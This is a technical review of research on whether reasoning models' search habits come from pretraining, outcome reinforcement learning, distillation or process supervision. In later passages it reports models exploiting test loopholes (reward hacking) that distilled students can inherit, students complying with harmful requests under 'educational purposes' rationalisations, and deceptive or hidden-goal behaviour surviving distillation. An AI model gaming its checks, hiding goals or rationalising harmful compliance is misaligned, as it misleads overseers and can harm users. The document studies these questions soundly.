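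Repeated selection can also produce a new ability. Suppose a proof needs five particular steps, and the base model takes each one 10% of the time. It will find the whole proof about once in 100,000 attempts, too rarely for training to reinforce it. But if training on easier problems first reinforces each step until the model takes it half the time, the model will find the proof about 3% of the time, and training on the proof itself can begin. The final model can then prove something the base model practically never could, even though each update only reinforced what the model could already write.

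The length of training and the order of the problems therefore matter. Yue and colleagues attribute the limits they found to current methods, suggesting that exploration may be too weak for such a large space of possible texts or that models need to interact with an environment over many turns. They tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and with each one the trained model's accuracy on a single attempt stayed more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher in the end. Making the trained model's output as varied as the base model's didn't close the gap either.

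Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. One of their coding models had trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side, arguing that training with a curriculum can extend it. The crossing curves are therefore good evidence about the training runs that Yue and colleagues examined, but they don't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

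### Knowing how to check and knowing when

Researchers can also find out what outcome training adds by trying to do without it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) describes hybrids in which a base model writes the text and a reasoning model influences it only at certain points.

They first sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories based on the model's activations. For each category, they then found a steering vector, a direction that makes the base model behave in the corresponding way when added to its activations. For example, one vector might make the base model check a result, and another might make it set a subgoal.

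While the hybrid works, both models predict the next token. If they agree, the base model simply carries on. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which category of behaviour is due, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model. The base model still writes the token itself. The researchers measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

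For instance, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.1% on a set of MATH problems, and the reasoning model made from it by outcome training scored 95.8%. The hybrid scored 81.8%, recovering about 60% of the gap between the two.

Across four models trained with outcome reward directly from a base model, recovery averaged about 76%, although the program steered only 5–12% of the tokens. The timing and the choice of behaviour both mattered. Picking a category at random reduced recovery to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the hybrids do worse than the base models. For distilled models, recovery averaged only 11%, which suggests that imitating a teacher changes a model differently than outcome reward does.

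Venhoff and colleagues conclude that base models can already carry out the individual operations of reasoning, and that outcome training mainly teaches them when to use each one. But the results are less consistent than the average implies. On the MATH problems, the hybrids recovered at least 83% of the gap for the two smallest models but only 49–60% for the two largest. Outcome training had improved accuracy most in the larger models, and much of their gain remains unexplained. The researchers also fitted the vectors to the reasoning model's tokens, so the hybrid relies on the trained model for more than when to use each operation.

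Knowing when to check is also a large part of what makes a solver goal-directed. Someone who can test a repair but rarely thinks to do it will often hand back a broken machine. If this account is right, pretraining supplies the separate skills, and outcome training organises them around getting the answer. Supporters of the pretraining view and of the training-objective view could both say that this supports their position.

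### What DeepSeek's base models had seen

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the base model, V3-Base, much of the credit for R1-Zero's search, even though R1-Zero seemed to show that a model could develop search from reward alone. V3-Base learned from web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code, which according to the paper exposed it to a significant volume of reasoning traces. On this account, the base model could therefore produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning could find the good ones and strengthen them.

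Models may have written some of the reasoning in the pretraining data. DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text, but its researchers noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 came out in December 2024, three months after o1, so R1-Zero may have learned its habits indirectly from an earlier reasoning model. This is less likely because OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought, but ordinary step-by-step answers from older models could still have helped.

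To rule out copying from reasoning models, DeepSeek ran a similar experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 updates of outcome training, the model averaged 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. On the 2025 AIME, which didn't exist when Alibaba released the base model, the outcome-trained model scored 18.1% and the instruction-tuned version 4.6%.

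Outcome training can evidently produce large gains without any traces from reasoning models in the pretraining data. The experiment is much weaker evidence about the effect of human text, since a model that specialises in mathematics has seen plenty of worked solutions. DeepSeek also takes the scores as a sign that the model developed advanced reasoning strategies by itself, but it reports only accuracy, with no counts of checking or backtracking that would confirm this.

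The result also casts doubt on DeepSeek's explanation for its early failures with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. DeepSeek's researchers attribute the failures to a lack of capacity and recommend larger base models, but Qwen2-Math-7B is no larger than the smaller of the two. A more natural explanation is that the Qwen model had learned more mathematics, so it produced enough successful attempts for the reward to reinforce. This would favour the pretraining view, although the early runs may have differed in other ways.

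R1-Zero also sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a chain of thought, although neither the reward nor the problems required it. DeepSeek's researchers suspect that this came from a pretraining corpus mostly in those two languages. When they trained R1, they added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

### What remains for the reward and the task

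This evidence weakens the training-objective view more than the task-demands view. Llama-3.2-3B received the same reward as Qwen but hardly learned to search, so outcome reward can't be sufficient on its own. Anyone who explains R1-Zero's behaviour by its reward also has to explain why that reward did so much less for other base models.

But selection needs a criterion, and pretraining doesn't supply one that favours careful search. Base models search carefully only now and then, among many hasty or confused answers. In Countdown, the reward made backtracking spread and other behaviours fade. Different training can have the opposite effect. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model on short worked answers, it verified less. Pretraining may make search available to a model, but the later training explains why the model uses it by default.

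The task-demands view is fairly consistent with the Countdown experiments. Llama didn't search and didn't get good at the game, and the models that did get good at it backtracked and checked their work, as the view predicts. The experiments refute the cruder idea that giving any model hard problems and a reward will make it discover how to search.

Someone who holds the task-demands view can also argue that human text contains so much checking because hard problems require it. Mathematicians check their proofs because unchecked proofs are often wrong, and programmers rerun their tests because repairs often fail. A model that imitates them picks up the same habits. On this account, the demands of the task still explain the model's behaviour, but they first influenced it through the people who wrote its training text.

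This reply is plausible but incomplete. People also show their working to teach, to persuade or to earn marks, and a model can imitate the habit even when the problem doesn't require it. Human writing is also a poor record of how people search for solutions, because writers usually delete their failed attempts. That would explain why Gandhi and colleagues found so little backtracking even in mathematical documents, and why a small amount of text that did contain it had such a large effect.

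One could test the reply by removing checking and backtracking from a pretraining corpus, training a base model on what remains, and then giving it a long run of outcome training on hard problems. If the model still learned to check its work, the problems and the reward would be enough to produce the behaviour without human examples. The closest test so far used a Llama model trained on text with little searching in it, and the model improved little. But it had only 250 steps of outcome training, and its original pretraining data was unfiltered.

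None of these experiments looked for standing goals. Pretraining alone would explain a standing goal less convincingly than it would explain a habit of checking sums, because an imitated character's aims can disappear when the prompt is removed.

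## Distillation: whether goal-directed behaviour survives when it is learned by imitation

A distilled reasoning model learns by imitating a teacher model and isn't rewarded for its own results, so if it checks its work, backtracks and persists, those habits can't come from such a reward. If a distilled model solves hard problems, it should search about as much as its teacher according to the task-demands view, but much less according to a strict training-objective view.

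### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek's six distilled models, which have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, learned from 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 of these were reasoning traces, mostly in mathematics and programming and typically several thousand tokens long. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the researchers sampled several responses to each question from a version of R1 that had finished its first stage of outcome training, and kept only the correct ones.

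One published trace shows the kind of text the students learned to predict. The problem is to find the whole number $n$ for which a certain minimum is also a whole number. The teacher derives a minimum of $\sqrt{n^4+289}$, writes that this seems too simple, and rechecks its derivation. It then factors 289, rejects a pair of factors that would make $n$ zero, finds $n = 12$, and substitutes 12 to confirm that the root is 145. To predict this text well, a student has to predict the expressions of doubt and the checks as well as the algebra.

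For comparison, DeepSeek gave a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters more than 10,000 steps of outcome training and no traces to copy.

| Test | GPT-4o | Qwen-32B, outcome training | Qwen-32B, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH | 74.6% | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9% | 55.0% | 62.1% |
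| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 32.9% | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The model trained to imitate R1's traces outscored the model trained directly with reinforcement learning on every test, and it scored about seven points below R1 on the AIME. Even the smallest distilled model scored 28.9% on the AIME, about three times GPT-4o's score.

This rules out the strictest training-objective view, that a model must itself receive outcome rewards before it can solve hard problems by long reasoning. It is weaker evidence about how much the two objectives differ, because the distilled model learned from a teacher with 671 billion parameters, while the outcome-trained model had to find every solution with its own 32 billion. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distillation is an economical way to improve small models, but that exceeding the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and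 more reinforcement learning.

### What the student has to copy

DeepSeek's comparison covers only accuracy, so other experiments are needed to show whether students really search. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from R1. The fine-tuned model's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, above OpenAI o1-preview's 44.6%, and it began to reflect on its ideas and revise them. Updating fewer than 5% of the parameters worked about as well, which suggests that the student learned a way of working and little new mathematics.

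Other groups needed even fewer examples. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2025 projects, s1 and LIMO, as evidence that about 1,000 well-designed examples can be enough to teach a model to reason at length. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on only 20 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. The fine-tuned model solved 17.1% of 256 recent competition problems, compared with 11.7% for a non-reasoning mathematics model more than twice its size. Fine-tuning on 50 traces raised its score to 19.3%.

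Twenty such traces contain about 70,000 tokens, far too little text to teach a model much mathematics, so most of the ability must already have been in the base model, as the pretraining view predicts. The same method barely improved base models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested whether the search in the traces matters or only the solutions. They collected 20,480 correct responses to mathematics questions from Qwen3-32B, each with a long passage of thinking followed by a tidy solution. They made a second set from the same responses with the thinking removed, and a third set of traces, with thinking included, for Countdown, the arithmetic game that Gandhi and colleagues used.

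| What Qwen3-14B-Base imitated | AIME 2024 | MATH | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.7% | 77.8% | 37.5% |
| Mathematics, solutions only | 17.0% | 82.4% | 40.3% |
| Mathematics, thinking and solutions | 66.0% | 95.1% | 55.1% |
| Countdown, with thinking | 41.7% | 91.5% | 43.8% |

Both mathematics students were trained on the same questions and solutions with the same objective, but only the one that had copied the thinking became much better at hard problems. The gap was also far wider on the AIME than on the easier MATH problems. This supports the task-demands view. The Countdown student was trained only on a toy game, but it did much better on the AIME than the mathematics student that had copied only the solutions. It had probably learned to try something, check it and backtrack, and applied this to mathematics.

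Removing the thinking also makes the training text shorter, so the weaker student may have had less room to compute. Li and colleagues investigated what a long trace has to contain. Training on 4,618 intact traces raised their student's average on four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 66.3%. Removing sentences with words such as "wait" from the traces lowered the trained student's average by only about three points. But when they shuffled the steps, the student scored 56.1%, no better than before training. When they deleted all the steps and left only the final write-up, it scored 49.5%.

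When Li and colleagues deleted two thirds of the steps, the student used reflective words 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but became less accurate. Students can evidently learn to use the words that accompany search without learning to search. Counts of words such as "wait" are therefore even weaker evidence of problem-directed search in distilled models than they were in R1-Zero.

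### How outcome reward can enter through the data

A proponent of the training-objective view can reply that outcome reward reached these students through their training data, because DeepSeek kept only the correct responses from a teacher trained on outcomes. Mathematically, this kind of imitation can come close to reinforcement learning.

Suppose first that a model has no teacher and imitates its own correct responses. For a question $x$, let $C$ be the set of correct responses and $p$ the probability that the model produces one of them:

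$$p = \sum_{y\in C}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is $p$ itself. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, its gradient is

$$\nabla p = \sum_{y\in C}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\in C\big]$$

The expectation on the right is the average update from supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses. Dividing by $p$ gives

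$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\in C\big] = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla\log p$$

For any one question, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning therefore push the model in the same direction and differ only in how hard they push. Fine-tuning pushes ten times as hard if the model succeeds 10% of the time, but only about 1.1 times as hard if it succeeds 90% of the time. Across many questions, fine-tuning thus gives more weight to those the model fails more often. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this result and show that GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm, approximately maximises another increasing function of the success rate $p$, the arcsine of $\sqrt{p}$.

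*STaR* (2022) used this kind of training, in repeated rounds, before reasoning models existed. In the earlier detour example, the model took the detour 5% of the time, and was right 90% of the time with it and 60% without it, so 7.3% of its correct solutions include the detour. If the model imitates those solutions perfectly and repeats the process, the share rises to 10.6% in the second round, passes half in the eighth and reaches 95% in the fifteenth. Although each round consists only of imitation, together the rounds have the same effect as outcome reward.

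This equivalence requires fresh samples from the model that is being trained. In distillation they come from a teacher instead, whose probabilities we can call $\mu$. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) sets out the supervised objective with the source of the samples written explicitly, which makes the difference easy to see. Leaving out the constant that normalises for the teacher's success rate, the student's update is

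$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

To get the student's own outcome gradient from the same samples, one would have to reweight each of them:

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

Suppose the teacher writes a proof in one attempt out of ten and the student would write it once in a million. The ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's is then 1 to 100,000, so outcome training would almost never reinforce that proof in the student. Distillation leaves out this ratio and gives the proof full weight, which helps explain why DeepSeek's distilled model did so much better than the one that had to find its own solutions.

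A student trained by imitation learns its teacher's habits whether or not they help it. If the teacher takes the detour 95% of the time, about 97% of its correct solutions will include it, so the student learns to take it about that often. Outcome reward determined the teacher's habits, and filtering for correct solutions made them slightly more common, but the student's own success has no effect on its training.

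### Wrong answers and other authors

Outcome reward can affect the traces through the training of the teacher that writes them and through the filter that keeps those with correct answers. Researchers have removed one or both to see which matters.

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, then fine-tuned base models on either the 22,222 correct solutions or the 25,778 wrong ones. The models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. They also improved on the training problems. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy rose from about 13% to 34.6% on problems for which it had seen only wrong answers, so it wasn't simply memorising those answers.

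The filter therefore contributed very little here. A solution can be sensibly organised and still be wrong because of one slip, and Yu and colleagues think student models learn the organisation. Li and colleagues found something similar with QwQ's much longer traces, where training on wrong answers lowered the average score by only 3.2 points. These results fit Gandhi and colleagues' finding that wrong Countdown solutions prepared a model for reinforcement learning as well as correct ones did.

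But the correctness of the training solutions matters more in some settings. When Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on Countdown solutions from Gemma-2-27B-IT, wrong solutions raised accuracy from near zero to between 16% and 21%, while correct ones raised it to between 34% and 38%. They didn't use reinforcement learning afterwards, which may explain why their result differs from Gandhi's. In Countdown, a wrong solution is a search that failed to reach the target, so a student model that copies it may learn to stop searching too early or return a wrong answer.

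In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained base models only on problems that they already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. These students improved about as much on the mathematics tests as students trained on a random selection. This counts against the idea that a model must itself train on problems that are hard for it before it can learn to reason well. The result is still compatible with the task-demands view, since the teacher may have learned its habits on harder problems.

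Even with the filter reversed, the traces still came from a teacher model, and Qwen3-4B had already been through reasoning training. Du and colleagues removed both influences by asking people to write the traces. Their volunteers, all former competitors in mathematics contests, solved 50 problems and described their thinking in great detail. Four successive versions added explicit false starts, simpler special cases and headings such as "But wait...". Models trained on these solutions solved 4% to 6% of the test problems, compared with 19.3% for the model trained on QwQ's solutions to the same 50 problems.

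Human text may be harder for a model to learn from, which could also explain why imitation worked when the solutions' writer had learned from outcomes and failed when it hadn't. The contrast may therefore support the training-objective view less strongly than it seems to. Chandra and colleagues found that models fitted human solutions less easily than synthetic ones, and that having a language model paraphrase the human solutions improved the results. Similarly, when Du and colleagues had a model edit their volunteers' solutions, the students' scores rose to between 8% and 10%.

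Unfamiliar style can't be the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues also trained models on thousands of correct solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model without long reasoning. These models solved 11% to 12%, about the same as the larger mathematics model. Asking Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to add self-checks and wrong turns didn't help, and the additions were superficial. The human solutions had a related problem. Du and colleagues observe that people usually write a solution after they have found it, so even a detailed account reconstructs the search instead of recording it.

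A reasoning model writes its trace while it searches, so the trace includes the wrong turns it took. If this explanation is right, outcome training matters to the student mainly because it produces large amounts of text that records real searches. People could in principle supply such text too, for instance by speaking aloud as they work. Du and colleagues remain optimistic about carefully chosen human data, and fifty written solutions are too few to show that it can't work.

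*SkillFactory* teaches a model the format of search without people or a stronger teacher. The researchers rearrange the model's own samples to resemble verification and retrying, then fine-tune the model on them before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model starts reinforcement learning with lower performance, but it ends up generalising better to harder versions of the task and uses the skills it was taught. Imitation seems to make these behaviours available, while outcome reward teaches the model to use them well. Venhoff and colleagues proposed much the same division of roles between base models and outcome training.

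### Unfamiliar tasks and the student's own mistakes

A student that has only memorised how its teacher solves familiar problems should fail when the problem changes. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* with a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

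| Text-only task, with changed rules | Before | After outcome training | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, games solved | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

Both methods started from an 11-billion-parameter model. Outcome training made it better at following rules it hadn't practised, whereas supervised fine-tuning removed almost all of its ability to navigate by them. A model that kept answering in compass directions, whatever the instructions, would fail in this way.

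A larger comparison, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), had similar results. Models that learned mathematics through reinforcement learning tended to improve at other tasks too, while those that learned it through supervised fine-tuning often got worse at them.

Ren and colleagues dispute the general conclusion. They note that Chu and colleagues' supervised examples contained no long chains of thought, so the student had no search to copy. They also reproduced the poor transfer from mathematics after one pass through their own traces, but it largely disappeared after eight passes. Performance on programming, science and following instructions typically fell at first, then recovered and rose above the base model's. Early in training, the students wrote very long answers and kept exploring unproductive paths. Later, their answers became shorter and more accurate,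 and the excessive exploration decreased. The students seem to have learned to imitate the appearance of search before they learned to search effectively.

Model size also mattered. Trained on the same traces, Ren and colleagues' weaker base models became long-winded and gained little, even in mathematics. Imitation can therefore produce problem-directed search that transfers to new subjects, but only if the student model is capable enough and gets enough training. Some of the reported advantage of outcome training comes from comparing it with short or poorly chosen supervised training.

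Distilled students may still be worse at recovering from mistakes. During training, a student predicts each token from text that its teacher wrote, but when it solves a problem alone, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. If a student makes a mistake at 1% of its steps, about 63% of its 100-step solutions will contain at least one. The teacher's traces do include corrections, but these are corrections of the teacher's own mistakes, which may differ in kind from the student's.

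Outcome training gives a model practice at correcting its own mistakes. In Chu and colleagues' experiments, a program flagged the model's wrong answers and let it try again with all its earlier attempts in view. The model generalised better when it had more of these rounds. This practice may account for some of the benefit that people attribute to the reward.

On-policy distillation could help to separate the effect of practice from the effect of reward. The student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, so the student trains on its own mistakes without a reward for the final result. If this student recovered from errors as well as an outcome-trained model of equal ability, practice would explain the difference between imitation-trained and outcome-trained models. If it still gave up sooner, the reward would be the more likely cause.

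A distilled student may also reach the right answer by steps other than the ones it writes down. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines a model trained on valid solutions to school mathematics problems, where a program can check every step. On problems like those in training, correct answers almost always came with valid traces. On the hardest problems, which needed longer reasoning than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic and failed only because they got the relationships in the problem wrong. The model may still have done useful reasoning internally, but a well-formed trace wasn't good evidence that it had followed the steps written there.

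Developers still add outcome training after imitation for long tasks in the world, where behaviourist wanting matters most. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer. Its developers first fine-tune it on recordings of successful tasks, then use outcome-based reinforcement learning to get past a plateau and improve its decisions over long tasks. This suggests that imitating the recordings hadn't made the agent reliable enough. However, recordings of successful tasks may contain few obstacles to recover from, so the limit could lie in the data rather than in imitation itself.

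### What else the student picks up

Filtering a teacher's responses for correctness keeps every response that passes the check, however the teacher produced it. If the teacher has learned to exploit loopholes in the tests, programs that do so enter the training set, and a student could learn to do the same from them without ever receiving a reward. A developer who wants to find out whether reward causes this behaviour therefore has to inspect the supervised data too.

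Ren and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on harmless-looking mathematical traces complied with harmful requests more often. The models rationalised this in their thinking, for instance by describing the answer as "for educational purposes". The effect was much larger when the training data included the thinking than when it contained only solutions, so Ren and colleagues attribute it to the reasoning habits rather than the mathematics.

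One could interpret this as behaviourist wanting. The students learned to imitate thousands of traces in which the solver works around each difficulty until it has an answer, and they may have treated a reason to refuse as another difficulty. But they started as base models with no training in refusing requests, and long thinking may just have made them better at producing whatever the user asked for. Either way, the user set the target, so the result isn't evidence of a standing goal.

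In an earlier debate about how different kinds of fine-tuning affect agency, one commenter predicted that a fresh predictor trained on a fine-tuned model's outputs would preserve goal-directed behaviour visible in those outputs, though perhaps by a different internal mechanism. The commenter also expected that many kinds of deceptive behaviour that appear only in other situations would disappear, because the training text wouldn't specify them well enough for the predictor to learn them.

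The distilled reasoning models support the first of these expectations. Their teachers' traces showed the search openly, and capable students learned it. The students' compliance with harmful requests complicates the second, because the mathematical text didn't specify that tendency. But there is no indication that the teachers had been hiding it, and the students had already learned from a vast amount of human text, which could have supplied whatever the traces didn't specify.

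A direct test would train a student on traces from a teacher with a known standing goal, using only traces in which that goal doesn't show. Researchers could then give the student new instructions that conflict with the goal and see whether it still pursues the goal. They would also need a second student, trained on traces from an otherwise identical teacher without the goal, to distinguish what the first student copied from what it already had.

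## Process supervision: whether hard problems can be solved without rewarding outcomes

Most distilled models copy a teacher that outcome reward has already shaped, so they can't show how a model would turn out without it. Process supervision is a cleaner test because the model can learn from its own attempts without being rewarded for their results. If models trained this way solved equally hard problems while pursuing results less persistently, developers could use the training objective to control how goal-directed a model becomes. If they turned out just as goal-directed, or couldn't solve the problems, Soares's argument that hard tasks require wanting would look much stronger.

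### The proposal and the first experiments

Ought's 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* made an influential case for process supervision. Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers break a task into steps that people understand and supervise each step directly. At the other, they optimise the whole system for its final results. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI much as engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope, which they expected to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, without having seen earlier copies succeed. It thought this was especially important for tasks such as forecasting decades ahead, where nobody can wait for the results. It also expected that capable systems rewarded for results would eventually game the measures used to judge them.

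Ought conceded that developers could "almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any single measure. In vision and language, systems optimised end to end had already replaced more structured ones. Researchers did not yet know whether process supervision could compete, and they tested it first on school mathematics.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways. They measured how often its final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step.

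They also built two scorers. The outcome-trained scorer reads a partial solution and predicts whether the final answer will be right. The process-trained scorer predicts whether the steps so far are correct, and was trained on human judgements of 1,560 solutions. In some experiments a scorer only ranked 96 finished solutions, and in others it also supplied the training signal. With the outcome-trained scorer, the model wrote 96 full solutions to each problem and learned to imitate the best. With the process-trained scorer, it wrote 96 versions of the next step, kept the best, continued from there, and learned to imitate the resulting solution.

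| Training | How the final answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers, after five worked examples in the prompt | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome-trained scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process-trained scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
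| Imitation, then training on outcome-trained scores | Outcome-trained scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then training on process-trained scores | Process-trained scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding only correct final answers produced about as many correct answers as imitating human solutions did, but with more errors in the reasoning. The two models trained on step scores were almost equally accurate, so choosing each step for its correctness reduced accuracy very little on these problems. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the process-trained scorer began as a copy of the outcome-trained one, and the researchers used final-answer accuracy to choose among five rounds of training. The counts of faulty steps are also noisy. The 3.4% figure could be anywhere from 0% to 6.8%, depending on whether one rater or both had to object to a step.

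In 2023 OpenAI moved to the harder MATH problems and collected 800,000 human judgements of individual solution steps. A scorer trained on them picked a correct solution for 78% of a representative set of test problems. It did better than a scorer trained on outcomes, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, but did not know whether the result would extend beyond mathematics. The scorer only ranked finished solutions, so the experiment shows that step judgements help to recognise good reasoning. A model trained on those judgements might behave quite differently from the one that wrote the solutions.

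### Two kinds of step score

Developers use the term "process supervision" both for training on estimates of eventual success and for training on judgements of the step itself, but the two kinds of score give a model very different incentives.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving an algebra problem. It substitutes a new variable, which raises the chance to 60%. Then it correctly expands a bracket, but the resulting expression is so long that the chance drops to 20%. Finally, it takes out a common factor and reaches the right answer. A trainer could reward each step by how much it changed the chance of success, or by whether a judge considers it correct.

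| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Change | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | – | – |
| Substitutes a variable | 0.6 | +0.3 | Correct |
| Expands a bracket | 0.2 | −0.4 | Correct |
| Factorises and solves | 1 | +0.8 | Correct |

The changes add up to 0.7, which is the final outcome, 1, minus the starting chance, 0.3. If the last step had led to a wrong answer, its change would have been −0.2 and the total −0.3, which is again the outcome minus the starting chance. Writing $V_k$ for the chance of success after step $k$, and $r$ for the outcome, all the intermediate terms cancel:

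$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(V_k - V_{k-1}) = V_K - V_0 = r - V_0$$

The model can't affect $V_0$, which is its chance of success before it writes anything. These step rewards therefore only spread the outcome reward over the steps, and maximising them is the same as maximising the outcome reward.

Giving each step credit only for its own change in value does not weaken the model's incentive to set up later steps, as long as the value estimates are accurate and keep up with the model. $V_k$ is the average outcome over all the ways the model might continue after step $k$, so each score already takes the future into account. On average, the step's own change, $V_k - V_{k-1}$, equals $r - V_{k-1}$, which is the weight the step would get from outcome reward with a baseline subtracted.

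A judge who checks only correctness gives all three steps full marks. Training on those marks neither discourages the unhelpful expansion nor favours the factorisation that solved the problem. A judge could also consider whether a step is useful, but then the model's incentives depend on how the judge decides that, particularly on whether the judge has seen how the attempt turned out.

Researchers often reward steps using estimates of success, because this doesn't require people to label each step. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a scorer on final answers, then labels the steps of a solution by how the scorer's confidence changes. Developers of agents may have little alternative. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers have to estimate this from eventual outcomes. A model rewarded for steps throughout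 its training can therefore still learn to pursue outcomes.

Human labels can also affect search. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, then labelled every step from there on as incorrect. Under this rule, attempt C at 17 × 24, which catches and fixes a mistake, would get no credit for the correction. A model trained on such labels might backtrack less simply because the labels never reward backtracking, so the reduction would be weak evidence about the effect of outcome reward.

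*P2S*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, handles early mistakes differently. It scores each step by how much that step raises the probability of completing a reference solution, and gives later steps more weight so that the model has room to explore and correct itself. The step scores apply only when every attempt at a question fails, because the answers alone would then give GRPO no training signal. The method outperformed the baselines on reading comprehension and medical questions. But the model wrote its reference solutions after seeing the right answer, so the step scores also contain information about the outcome.

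### What the theorem on step rewards implies

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that outcome rewards can be nearly as informative as step rewards. The proof assumes a task with $H$ steps, each with a true reward, and a record of $N$ attempts. The record includes the reward for every step under process supervision, but only each attempt's total reward under outcome supervision.

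The method recovers the missing step rewards by finding values that add up to the recorded totals. If one attempt consists of steps A and B and earns 1, while another consists of A and C and earns 0, then B must be worth 1 more than C. With enough varied attempts, least-squares regression can estimate the rest. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use these estimates.

For a policy $\pi$, meaning a way of choosing actions, let $J(\pi)$ be its true expected total reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ the total according to the estimates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

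$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. $C$ measures how well the recorded attempts cover what $\pi$ does. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state and how often that happens in the recorded attempts. For a fixed level of accuracy, the number of attempts needed grows with the cube of the number of steps rather than exponentially.

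A chain of thought fits the coverage condition poorly. If the recorded attempts at a maze with 20 forks turned at random, a policy that always turns left follows its complete route about a million times as often as those attempts did. But when the paths rejoin after every fork, the policy makes each turn only twice as often, so $C$ is 2. In a chain of thought the paths never rejoin, because the state includes everything the model has written so far. At the last step, $C$ is therefore as large as the ratio for the whole text. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is much weaker.

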